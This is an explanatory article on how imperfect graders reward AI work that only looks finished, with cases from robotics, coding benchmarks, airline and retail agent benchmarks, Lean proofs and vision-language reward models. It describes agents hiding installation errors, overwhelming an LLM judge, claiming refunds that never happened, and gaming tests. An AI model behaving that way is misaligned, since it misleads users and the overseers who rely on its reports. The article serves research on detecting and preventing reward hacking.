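# Rewarding work that looks done instead of work that is done

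## How a grader can reward work that was not done

Developers train many AI systems by trial and error. A system makes an attempt, a grader scores it, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more common. The grader may be a person, an ordinary program or another AI model, and it usually has to judge from limited evidence whether an attempt achieved the task. When it gives a high score to an attempt that looks finished but isn't, training makes such attempts more common too. Researchers treat this as a form of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving what the reward is meant to measure.

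OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp an object, with people judging its progress from video. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it "only appeared to be grasping it". From a single camera angle, a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it.

The training method explains how a mistake like that spreads. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which a person watches two clips of a robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict those picks, and the robot is trained to maximise the score the network predicts. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, so the network extended each human judgement, right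 or wrong, to many attempts that nobody watched. In the experiments, contractors got a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds over the average comparison. For several simulated robots, their instructions were to judge only events they had seen in the clip. That is a sensible way to keep guesswork out of the data, but under a rule like that, a hand that seems to close on an object counts as a grasp.

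The outcome somebody wanted in this case is an object held in a hand. The description that stands in for that outcome is an instruction to grasp the object. The grader's evidence is a flat clip from one camera. Training acts on the grader's score, which depends on the description and the evidence but not directly on the outcome.

### Basic terms

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as the rule an agent follows to choose an action in a given state. Here the policy is the language model in training, which gives a probability distribution over possible answers. The grader is whatever supplies the reward, a number that marks how desirable an action or state is. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase its expected total reward.

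A grader can credit an attempt that did not achieve the outcome (a false positive) or reject one that did (a false negative). Both errors do harm, but *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of faulty graders, ties false positives more directly to reward hacking, because they let a model earn high reward in training without solving the task.

Many graders give a score on a scale instead of a pass or a fail. Developers often summarise the quality of these graders with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *ROC Curves and AUC* explains this as the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

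A policy that chases a learned reward and nothing else may end up exploiting the errors in it. For that reason, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers typically add a KL penalty, which holds the policy close to its starting behaviour. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(current policy ‖ starting policy)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. In practice developers estimate it by comparing the probabilities that the two policies give to the same output. The penalty limits how far the policy moves. It contains no information about the outcome, so it resists a move towards real completion just as it resists a move towards fakes.

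*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) gives a formal definition of reward hacking and illustrates it with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is worth 1 to the owner but the reward counts only the attic, then cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner values those choices at 1 and 2. A stand-in reward is open to hacking when it reverses the owner's ranking of two choices in this way.

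### Three causes of false credit

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that human raters, AI judges and programs that check answers share one weakness. Each reduces a complex aim to a simple score, so very different behaviours, such as writing a valid proof and fabricating one, can get the same score. That seems right, but it is too general to help someone repair a grader, because they need to know where the information was lost. There are three main places to look.

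A grader can reward work that was not done when the evidence it is given does not show the outcome. This happened with the grasping robot. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could estimate depth, without changing the raters or the task.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal software example. An agent must install graphics drivers and then a second package, CUDA, and the rater sees only the log. The agent can divert the error messages from the second installation, so that a failure leaves no trace. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent never tried to install it, or it tried, failed and hid the error. If the rater thinks the second explanation is unlikely enough, training produces an agent that hides errors. The paper also shows that, when the state fully determines what the rater sees, standard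 training on the rater's feedback maximises how good the attempts look to the rater. If the best-looking policy is not truly the best, it must inflate its apparent performance, give up some real performance to make a good impression (for example, by filling the log with detail the user would rather not have), or both. The same problem arises when the rater relies on an agent's own claim to have finished.

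**Loose matching.** A grader may have enough evidence for a careful person to see the failure, but still give credit because it matches the work to the description of success too loosely. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, reports an example from an experiment that used its grader as a reward. The grader included a language model that judged the less mechanical comparisons. On search tasks, where a successful attempt needs only one write action, the agent learned to fill that action with strings of increasingly complex code. These overwhelmed the judge, which began to pass bad attempts. Adding a style check, identical for every task, stopped this. The same problem occurs in robotics. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a visual reward model that scored opening the wrong drawer as highly as opening the right one, and identifies which failures of this kind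 training will amplify.

A grader can reward work that was not done when the task description leaves out part of what somebody wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, retell the case of an agent that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward was based on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent earned it by flipping the red block over. A fuller description would add that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. Without those conditions, even a perfect grader with perfect evidence would have rewarded the flip. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), some agents earned full reward on command-line tasks without doing what was intended, because the grader lacked the necessary checks.

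A rough test for telling the causes apart is to show the grader's evidence to a careful person who knows what the requester wanted. If that person cannot tell whether the attempt succeeded, evidence is missing. If they can see that it failed, an attempt that breaks the description as written suggests loose matching, and one that satisfies it suggests an incomplete description. The fix depends on the cause, since a better judge doesn't help when the hand hides the object. Real cases can mix all three causes, and a rater with a two-second clip and a one-sentence instruction is exposed to all of them. Tampering is a separate problem. An agent with access to its grader may rewrite it, which is a security weakness and has little to do with whether the work looks done.

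### Honest errors and deception earn the same credit

A model can be rewarded for work it has not done without intending to deceive. Suppose one model writes a function that works on every input in the test suite but crashes on an empty list, which the suite does not include. Another writes code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Both pass and receive a reward of 1. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) points out that the training objective depends only on the total probability that the grader accepts an answer, so it does not distinguish correct answers from accepted errors.

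The policy also does not have to know anything about the grader. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* assumes only repeated feedback, in which training samples answers, rewards some of them and makes those more likely. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a flaw in the reward, from an agent's point of view, is "simply how the environment works". Their example was a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and therefore closes its eyes. Lang and colleagues accordingly leave intention out of their definition of deceptive inflation. A policy meets the definition if, compared with a reference policy, it makes the rater overestimate its results by more and also looks better to the rater. Other researchers include intention in their definition of deception. Whether a model intends to deceive does not change its reward, but it may matter a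 good deal for predicting what the model will do elsewhere.

The training logs therefore cannot show whether false credit exists. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible worlds with the same policy and grader, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. The grader gives the same rewards in both, so the logs have the same distribution, and a monitor that reads only the logs will raise the alarm equally often in each. Detecting false credit requires measuring the outcome by other means. Such a measure is called a reference check when it is kept out of the reward and used to test the grader or the policy.

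### A worked example

In an invented example, a policy makes 100 attempts at a task. It completes the task in 10, only appears to complete it in 20, and plainly fails in 70. The grader passes 95% of the completed attempts, 60% of those that only appear complete, and 2% of the plain failures.

| Kind of attempt | Attempts | Pass rate | Passed | Graded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Done | 10 | 95% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
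| Only looks done | 20 | 60% | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Plainly fails | 70 | 2% | 1.4 | 68.6 |
| All | 100 | | 22.9 | 86.1 |

The grader is right on about 86% of attempts, but of the 22.9 attempts it passes on average, only 9.5, or about 41%, are done. Moya and colleagues call the other 59% the hacked share. Accuracy makes the grader look better than it is because 70 easy failures dominate the count (a grader that rejected everything would be right 90% of the time). AUROC has the same problem. With a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0, it is 0.90 over all attempts but only about 0.68 when finished work is compared with look-alikes.

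The simplest way to train on the passed attempts is to have the policy imitate them. If it reproduces their mix exactly, its next batch contains about 41% real completions, 52% look-alikes and 6% plain failures. A developer who tracked only real completions, which have quadrupled, would miss that look-alikes have risen from 20% to 52%. They rose because the policy learned from the passed attempts how to make work look done as well as how to do it. The pass rate has climbed from 23% to 71%, well above the rate of real completion. The grader has not changed, but it is now right on only about 66% of attempts, since most of the easy failures that kept its accuracy up are gone.

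The outcome of later rounds depends on how the 60% pass rate is spread across the look-alikes. If each look-alike has a 60% chance of passing, real completion passes more often and gradually becomes more common, with its share rising to about 56% and then 66%. But the average is also 60% if 12 of the 20 look-alikes are of a kind that always passes and the other 8 never pass. In that case, the reliable kind passes more often than real completion, which passes 95% of the time, and the share of finished work stalls a little above 40% and then slips. A KL penalty would slow these changes without affecting which kind of attempt passes most often.

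Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that the distinction between random and systematic errors accounts for much of the apparent disagreement about imperfect graders. Random errors depend on nothing about an answer except whether it is correct, and they mostly slow learning. One analysis in the survey predicts that the speed of learning is proportional to one minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. The invented grader has a false-positive rate of 15% and a false-negative rate of 5%, so if its errors were random, a policy would learn at roughly 80% of full speed. Systematic errors depend on some other property of the answer, and a policy can learn to produce that property. In one experiment on arithmetic tasks, false positives tied to the word "python" left the policy correct 0.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% with a clean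 grader. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

False positives do not necessarily multiply during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 programming tasks with tests that let some wrong programs through. The amount of wrong but rewarded code stayed flat, and the model still improved. This may be because the errors were specific to individual tasks, so what the model learned from a gap in one task's tests was of little use on others.

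## Defining the finished state and checking it directly

An end-state check is a program that inspects what an attempt at a task leaves behind, such as database rows, files on a disk or the positions of objects in a simulator. It ignores how finished the work looks and the agent's account of what happened. A developer can use one when the task's outcome leaves a record that a program can read.

To define the finished state, a developer turns the request into a list of conditions that covers what must be true afterwards and what must not have changed. Each condition needs a record that would prove it.

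### A flight refund

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, although the database had no record of it. Advani calls this false success and found it in nearly half of the failed airline and retail conversations on one benchmark and in about three quarters of the failures examined on another.

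In an invented version of the case, a customer asks the airline to cancel reservation ZK41 and refund the $686 fare to the card that paid for it. The ticket is refundable. The agent's last message is "Your refund has been processed." The end-state check would need something like this:

| Condition | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|
| The reservation is cancelled | The status in the ZK41 row of the reservations table has changed from "booked" to "cancelled" |
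| The customer gets $686 back, once | The refunds table has exactly one new row for ZK41, with the amount 686.00 |
| The money goes to the original card | The card ID in that row matches the one in the original payment row |
| The payment company has accepted the refund | The payment company's log lists the refund as accepted |
| Nothing else has changed | Apart from the freed seat, every other row matches a copy of the database from before the agent started |

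The agent could send the same message if there were no refund row, a row for $68.60, a row with somebody else's card, or two rows for the full amount. The word "exactly" in the second condition matters because an agent that retries after a slow response may pay the customer twice, and a check that only looks for a refund row would miss the second payment.

A database row is good evidence only if the agent can't write it directly. If the agent can enter "refunded" in a status field without triggering a payment, the field records only the agent's claim. AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps, has a field like this. Advani explains that agents there finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a supervisor database, and the benchmark decides separately whether they completed the task. The payment company's log is stronger evidence of a refund because the agent has no access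 to it. Even that log doesn't prove that the money reached the customer's account, which may take days, so the developer has to decide which step of the refund to check.

### How τ²-bench and AppWorld check state

τ²-bench is a benchmark for customer-service agents, in which a language model plays the customer. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, list five kinds of check that a task can use. The grader can compare the database with a target, run assertions (true-or-false tests) on the final state, or look for required information in the agent's messages. It can also confirm that the expected actions appear in the record of the conversation, or test a plain-language statement against that record, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". For airline and retail tasks, *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains, a run passes only if the final database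 strictly matches the expected one and the agent has also communicated what the task requires.

The telecom tasks use only assertions. Barres and colleagues built them from small parts, each with three kinds of function. An initialisation function creates a problem, for example by putting the customer's simulated phone in airplane mode. A solution function fixes it by switching airplane mode off. An assertion function tests the result, for example whether the phone has service. Before a task enters the benchmark, a program confirms that the assertions hold once all the solution functions have run, and that the task remains unsolved until then. Combining these parts produced 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

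AppWorld simulates nine apps, including Gmail, Venmo and Amazon, with 101 database tables that describe around 100 fictional users. Agents write code to operate the apps. According to *ProST* (2025), the grader then runs several hand-written assertions on the final database, and all of them must pass.

Comparing the whole database with a target catches damage that nobody anticipated, because any unexpected change counts as a failure. But it also fails an agent that solved the problem in a legitimate way that the task's author overlooked. Assertions leave room for other solutions but miss any damage they don't cover. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found a few cases on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, in which a plain-language assertion correctly accepted an alternative solution that the database comparison penalised. The refund check above combines the two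 methods, with assertions for the rows that should change and an exact comparison for the rest.

### Passing by doing nothing

Some requests should leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a τ-bench task in which a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. An agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same state as one that correctly refuses. An agent that returned immediately scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. Some tasks also require certain text in the reply, but this helps only if the text is hard to produce by accident. When the required text is "4", an agent can pass by sending random answers or all the data it has.

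That 38% is close to what a real model can score. In tests by Cao and colleagues, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded in 40% of airline runs and passed all four attempts on only 18% of the tasks. An agent that does nothing gets the same result every time, so it would score 38% on both measures if the two studies used the same version of the tasks. Cao and colleagues also found runs that passed by accident. The simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, before the agent could carry it out.

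A developer can find many of these passes before training by running the check on the untouched starting state. If the check passes, it needs another condition. When the correct outcome is a refusal, the check might also require a log entry showing that the agent looked up the fare rules and a message that gives the customer the right reason. Pairing each task with a nearly identical one in which the ticket is refundable also helps, because no fixed response passes both. The program that validates the telecom tasks in τ²-bench prevents the problem by rejecting any task that is already solved at the start.

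### Correct results from broken procedures

An airline may require its agents to get a customer's confirmation before they cancel anything, but an agent that skips this step can still leave the right rows in the database.

Cao and colleagues measured how often something like this happens on τ-bench. Three models attempted the airline and retail tasks, four times each. GPT-5 then judged the transcripts, with access to the company's policy and the task's correct answer. A success still counted only if the judge found that the agent had met six requirements. The agent had to follow the policy, describe the policy accurately, report its own actions accurately, report the data it had retrieved accurately, respect the customer's wishes, and answer the customer's questions. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the original successes failed this stricter test.

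| Agent | Retail success | Retail, no violations | Airline success | Airline, no violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

The stricter test also changes which model scores higher. Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking on retail tasks when only the end state counts, but clearly loses to it when the procedure counts too. Many of Mistral's failures involved invented flight details or wrong refund amounts, which a customer would care about even if the database was correct.

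The violations seem to be mostly real. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected and agreed with it in about 94% to 95% of cases. They could not find violations the judge had missed this way, and the judge, GPT-5, was evaluating its own transcripts as well as those of the other two models.

A bigger uncertainty is what should count as a violation. The six-point test treats a badly worded rule and a forbidden refund as equally disqualifying. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports an even higher figure on τ²-bench, where 48 of 58 fully rewarded runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. But most of the violations it counted across Claude's runs were cases of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which breaks the system's protocol but may harm nobody. A developer who wants to train on procedure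 should first decide which violations are serious enough to fail an attempt.

Some of those rules can go into the end-state check if the system keeps a log that the agent can't edit. If customers confirm by pressing a button, a program can test whether the confirmation came before the cancellation. It can also test whether the agent opened another customer's file. A program can less easily test whether the agent explained the refund policy accurately, because the grader has to interpret the explanation.

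### Code that passes its tests

For a programming task, the end state is the changed code, and the usual check is to run tests on it. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 issues, such as bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. It uses tests that fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and tests that already pass and should keep passing. As in the refund list, the first group checks what must become true and the second checks what must stay the same.

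METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares these tests with the decisions of maintainers, the people who control what goes into a project. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so their decisions were noisy. METR therefore divided the AI patches' approval rates by 68%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

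They had different reasons for doing so. Some patches only appeared to succeed, because they failed to solve the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests didn't check. METR doesn't read the result as a hard limit on what agents can do, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, which human contributors usually get. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the gap may be different for current models.

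Tests can also reject finished work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audits 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited problems the tests were too narrow, enforcing details a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so valid solutions without that name crashed. In another 18.8% the tests were too wide, as when they covered three bugs and the problem description covered only one.

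Narrow tests are especially misleading when a model has seen the original fix during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not require, and the model's reasoning shows that it knew the parameter from a later version of the software. Passing that problem is evidence of memory more than of skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and the research group Epoch AI's page on it, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

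OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Human reviewers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that pass incomplete fixes, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, asked maintainers to write the grading criteria for tasks from their own projects. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark. Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet for a maintainer to accept it, and failing any of them sets the score to zero. Programs check that the code works and that the patch stays within limits on which files and how many lines it may change. They also run the agent's own tests on the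 old code, where the tests must fail, because a test that passes before the fix can't show that the fix works. A language model adapts the reference tests to the agent's code so that valid solutions aren't rejected over a function name. Another language-model check covers code quality, so the benchmark is only partly an end-state check.

Before the criteria go into use, each task's author also tries to pass them with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or adversarial programmer might, and then writes an unusual but valid solution to see whether the criteria reject it. Lu and colleagues report a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, though they are comparing their own benchmark.

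Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds 43% more blocking criteria and gives thoroughness more weight. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. A maintainer's decision to merge is also an imperfect measure. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, and Cognition's reviews often found subtle problems in those changes.

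When the benchmark came out in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. These figures are averages of weighted scores, so 45.5% does not mean that maintainers would accept nearly half of the model's patches. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the previous version gave zero to runs in which the agent used the internet unfairly, for example by consulting sources that contain the solution.

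### Proofs and what they prove

Mathematics seems to offer the cleanest direct check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write statements and proofs in a formal language, and a program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. AI systems have become very good at this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

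The proof checker can verify that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what was intended. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Suppose someone formalises it with "for some n" in place of "for every n". The new statement looks similar, but it follows from the case n = 4 alone, which Fermat proved in the 17th century, so the checker would correctly accept a proof of just that case.

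Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them. A theorem might assume, perhaps through two definitions far apart in a long file, that n is both greater than 2 and less than 2. Formal definitions can also differ from ordinary usage. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different there.

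Proofs about software have the same weakness, because a specification can leave out what must not change. A specification for a sorting program might require only that the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input.

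The danger is greatest when one system writes both the statement and the proof and earns reward whenever the checker accepts them, because weak statements are easier to prove. It is safer for people to settle on the statement before the system tries to prove it. The grader can then confirm that the submitted proof is for exactly that statement and list the axioms it uses, since Lean lets users declare an unproved claim as an axiom. To test the statement itself, a developer can derive simple known consequences from it, look for counterexamples in small cases, and show that its assumptions can all hold at once. Someone who understands the subject still has to read the statement and its definitions, but these are usually far shorter than the proof.

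### Which tasks allow a direct check

Evaluators can rely mainly on an end-state check when a reliable record shows the outcome and the requester's wishes fit into a short list. Such tasks include changing a phone's settings, moving files and placing a block at given coordinates in a simulator. Proving a theorem also qualifies once experts have agreed on the formal statement.

Most software work and customer service can be checked this way only in part. A program can test whether the code runs or the refund exists, but it can't easily test whether the code will be hard to maintain or whether the customer got an honest explanation. A sensible arrangement is to reject any work that fails the direct check, as FrontierCode does with its blockers, and to have another grader score the qualities that the check can't test. This arrangement depends on a good direct check, and the narrow tests in SWE-bench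 Verified would have rejected plenty of good work.

Summaries, advice and designs need a grader that interprets them, because no record shows whether a summary is faithful or a design is good. Physical work outside a simulator often needs one too, because the finished state may be clear but not recorded anywhere. A household robot's owner knows what it means for a cup to be in the sink, but no database records where the cup is. Unless the developer installs a sensor that detects it, the grader has to rely on camera images.

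## Grading images and video against a sentence

A camera can show whether a cup is in a sink, but a grader needs some way to compare the image with the instruction. An early method that takes little compute turns both into vectors (lists of numbers) and rewards the policy when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. Newer graders are vision-language models (VLMs) that take a video and an instruction and output a progress score or a verdict. Both methods have rewarded robots and game-playing agents for tasks they had not done, though the reasons partly differ.

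### Rewarding similarity

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, consists of one neural network for images and another for text. Training pulls the vector of a picture towards the vector of its own caption and pushes mismatched pairs apart. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP to grade a simulated humanoid robot. They described each task in a short phrase such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The reward was the cosine of the angle between the phrase's vector g and the vector s of the current image:

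reward(s) = (g · s) / (‖g‖ ‖s‖)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Much of an image, such as the floor or the lighting, has nothing to do with the task. To reduce its influence, the researchers added a correction that uses a second phrase, the baseline, to describe the scene without the goal. For the kneeling task the baseline is just "a humanoid robot", with vector b. The direction from b to g then stands for the change the task asks for. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the corrected reward is

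reward(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α p(s) + (1 − α) s − g‖²

where p(s) is the point closest to s on the line through b and g. Setting α to 0 gives back the plain cosine. Setting it to 1 makes the grader ignore everything about the image except its position along that line. Most values in between worked better than either extreme.

The robot learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It managed "hands on hips" 64% of the time and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. One of the researchers judged the attempts, and counted a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. Only the largest public CLIP model was good enough. The look of the scene also mattered. In one test, changing the textures raised the success rate from 36% to 91%, and moving the camera as well raised it to 100%. Rocamonde and colleagues expected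 larger models to overcome most of the remaining problems.

Poses suit this method unusually well. A single frame shows whether a robot is kneeling, and few images of the robot in other poses would match the description. Most household requests suit it less well because they involve a relation between objects or several steps in a particular order.

### Right objects, wrong relation

Suppose a vector had only three numbers: the first shows whether there is a cup, the second shows whether there is a sink, and the third is positive if the cup is inside the sink and negative if it is outside. The phrase "a cup in the sink" would have the vector (1, 1, 0.3). Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, without such clear meanings.

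| Image | Vector | Cosine with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Cup in the sink | (1, 1, 0.3) | 1.00 |
| Cup beside the sink | (1, 1, −0.3) | 0.91 |
| Sink without a cup | (0, 1, 0) | 0.69 |

The relation barely affects the score because its number is small. CLIP's training plausibly produces vectors like this, since the objects alone are usually enough to identify a photo's caption among unrelated ones. A robot then earns most of the available reward by bringing the cup near the sink, and a shadow or a new camera angle could easily shift the score by more than the remaining 0.09. The baseline correction can reweight the parts of the vector, but it can't restore a relation that the vector hardly records.

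*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of this problem. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so their vectors may be close although the results differ. Similarity can also stay high when an agent skips a step or does the steps in the wrong order. To test for this, the researchers took recordings that matched their instructions and spoiled the match by playing frames backwards, adding "do not" to an instruction, swapping the order of two steps, or cutting a step out. The graders kept giving high scores. The researchers had already fine-tuned them on expert play from the same games, so unfamiliar pictures can't be the whole explanation.

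### False rewards and missed rewards

Huang and colleagues then used the graders to train agents in three games. *Montezuma's Revenge* is an old Atari adventure, Minigrid is a grid world where the agent must visit objects in sequence, and Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. Each game gave rare rewards for real success, and the grader added rewards for following a written walkthrough. One grader, Pixl2R, scored only the current frame, while the other, ELLM-, scored how the scene had changed.

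In all three games, agents with either grader did worse than agents with no added reward, although the difference in Montezuma was tiny. In Minigrid, Pixl2R cut the score in half. A map of where the Montezuma agents earned rewards showed them scattered across the level, including some for falling off cliffs.

To find out which kind of error caused the damage, the researchers built an artificial grader with access to the game's internal state, so that they could add errors on purpose. One version withheld a given percentage of the true rewards for completing subtasks. Another gave a single false reward of 0.1 in the same percentage of irrelevant states. The false rewards hurt more, even though each was only a tenth the size of a true one, because they direct the agent toward the wrong states, while missed rewards only leave it with less guidance.

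The paper supports this with a theoretical argument that treats the grader's reward as an estimate, h(s), of V*(s), the most reward an agent could still collect from state s. If the estimate is never too high, an earlier result limits how much its bias can hurt the agent's performance. Missed rewards only lower the estimate, so the limit still holds, but a single false reward can raise the estimate above V*(s), and then the limit is no longer guaranteed.

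This is good evidence that false rewards are dangerous, but it doesn't settle the general comparison. Losing a guarantee doesn't necessarily mean performing badly, and equal error percentages produced unequal numbers of errors because a game has far more irrelevant states than subtasks. The agents could also fall back on the game's own reward. When a grader supplies the only reward, it must recognise some successes for the policy to learn anything.

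### Paying once, and less for common credits

Huang and colleagues designed a reward called BiMI (binary mutual information) to reduce false credit. It pays for each instruction only once, and only if the similarity reaches a threshold q. To set q, the developer collects recordings that really do match their instructions and chooses the level that 90% of them reach. BiMI also pays less for instructions that the grader credits often:

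reward = 1 − p if the similarity is at least q, and 0 otherwise

Here p is the instruction's share of all the credits in the previous round of training. If "climb the ladder" accounts for 40% of the credits, it earns 0.6. The idea is that a grader that keeps detecting ladder-climbing is probably wrong about much of it. The threshold is set using only successes, so it guarantees that most real successes pass but doesn't limit how many failures also pass.

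The table compares average game scores. DEIR is a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it makes no use of instructions.

| Added reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, plus DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
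| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- with BiMI, plus DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

BiMI tripled Pixl2R's score in Minigrid, and together with DEIR it did much better in Montezuma than DEIR did alone. In Crafter it made both graders worse. Agents there have to repeat chores such as drinking water to survive, and BiMI gives less reward for events that happen often. Using the threshold without that reduction raised Crafter scores slightly, to 10.7 and 11.1. But the best Crafter agents had no similarity grader, and in Minigrid DEIR alone scored nearly as high as the two combined. BiMI clearly limits the damage from a bad similarity grader, but it made the grader worth using only in Montezuma.

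### Models that watch the video

A generative VLM takes an ordered series of frames and an instruction, and writes an answer. In principle it can compare the scene before and after, which a single similarity score does poorly.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 recordings of real robots. Each model scored the final state from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met), and a person had confirmed the correct score for each recording. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 points on average, GPT-5 by 0.81, Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, by 0.91. This measure treats a score one point too high the same as a score one point too low, so it doesn't distinguish generous graders from strict ones.

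Gemini Robotics-ER gave 5 out of 5 to a recorded attempt to pull a drawer out, even though the gripper ended up beside the handle and the drawer stayed closed. It gave 2 out of 5 to another attempt in which the drawer opened. It also gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but ended up holding it above the towel.

The researchers then asked the model to describe the videos. For the closed drawer, it correctly listed the wooden box, the black handle and a can of green beans in the background. It then reported that the fingers closed around the handle and the arm dragged the box, neither of which the video clearly shows. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills gaps in the evidence with what usually happens in such videos. That would make it least reliable on near misses, which look like the usual video until the last moment.

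Robot datasets may encourage this habit because they consist mostly of successful demonstrations. The researchers created failures from the same videos by changing the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos off before the task was complete. A fairly small model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on this data, was off by 0.67 points, slightly better than GPT-5 mini. A version half that size was off by 0.85 points when trained with the manufactured failures and 1.45 when trained without them.

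The improvement carried over to training on a real robot arm. The table gives success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of reward | Put monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

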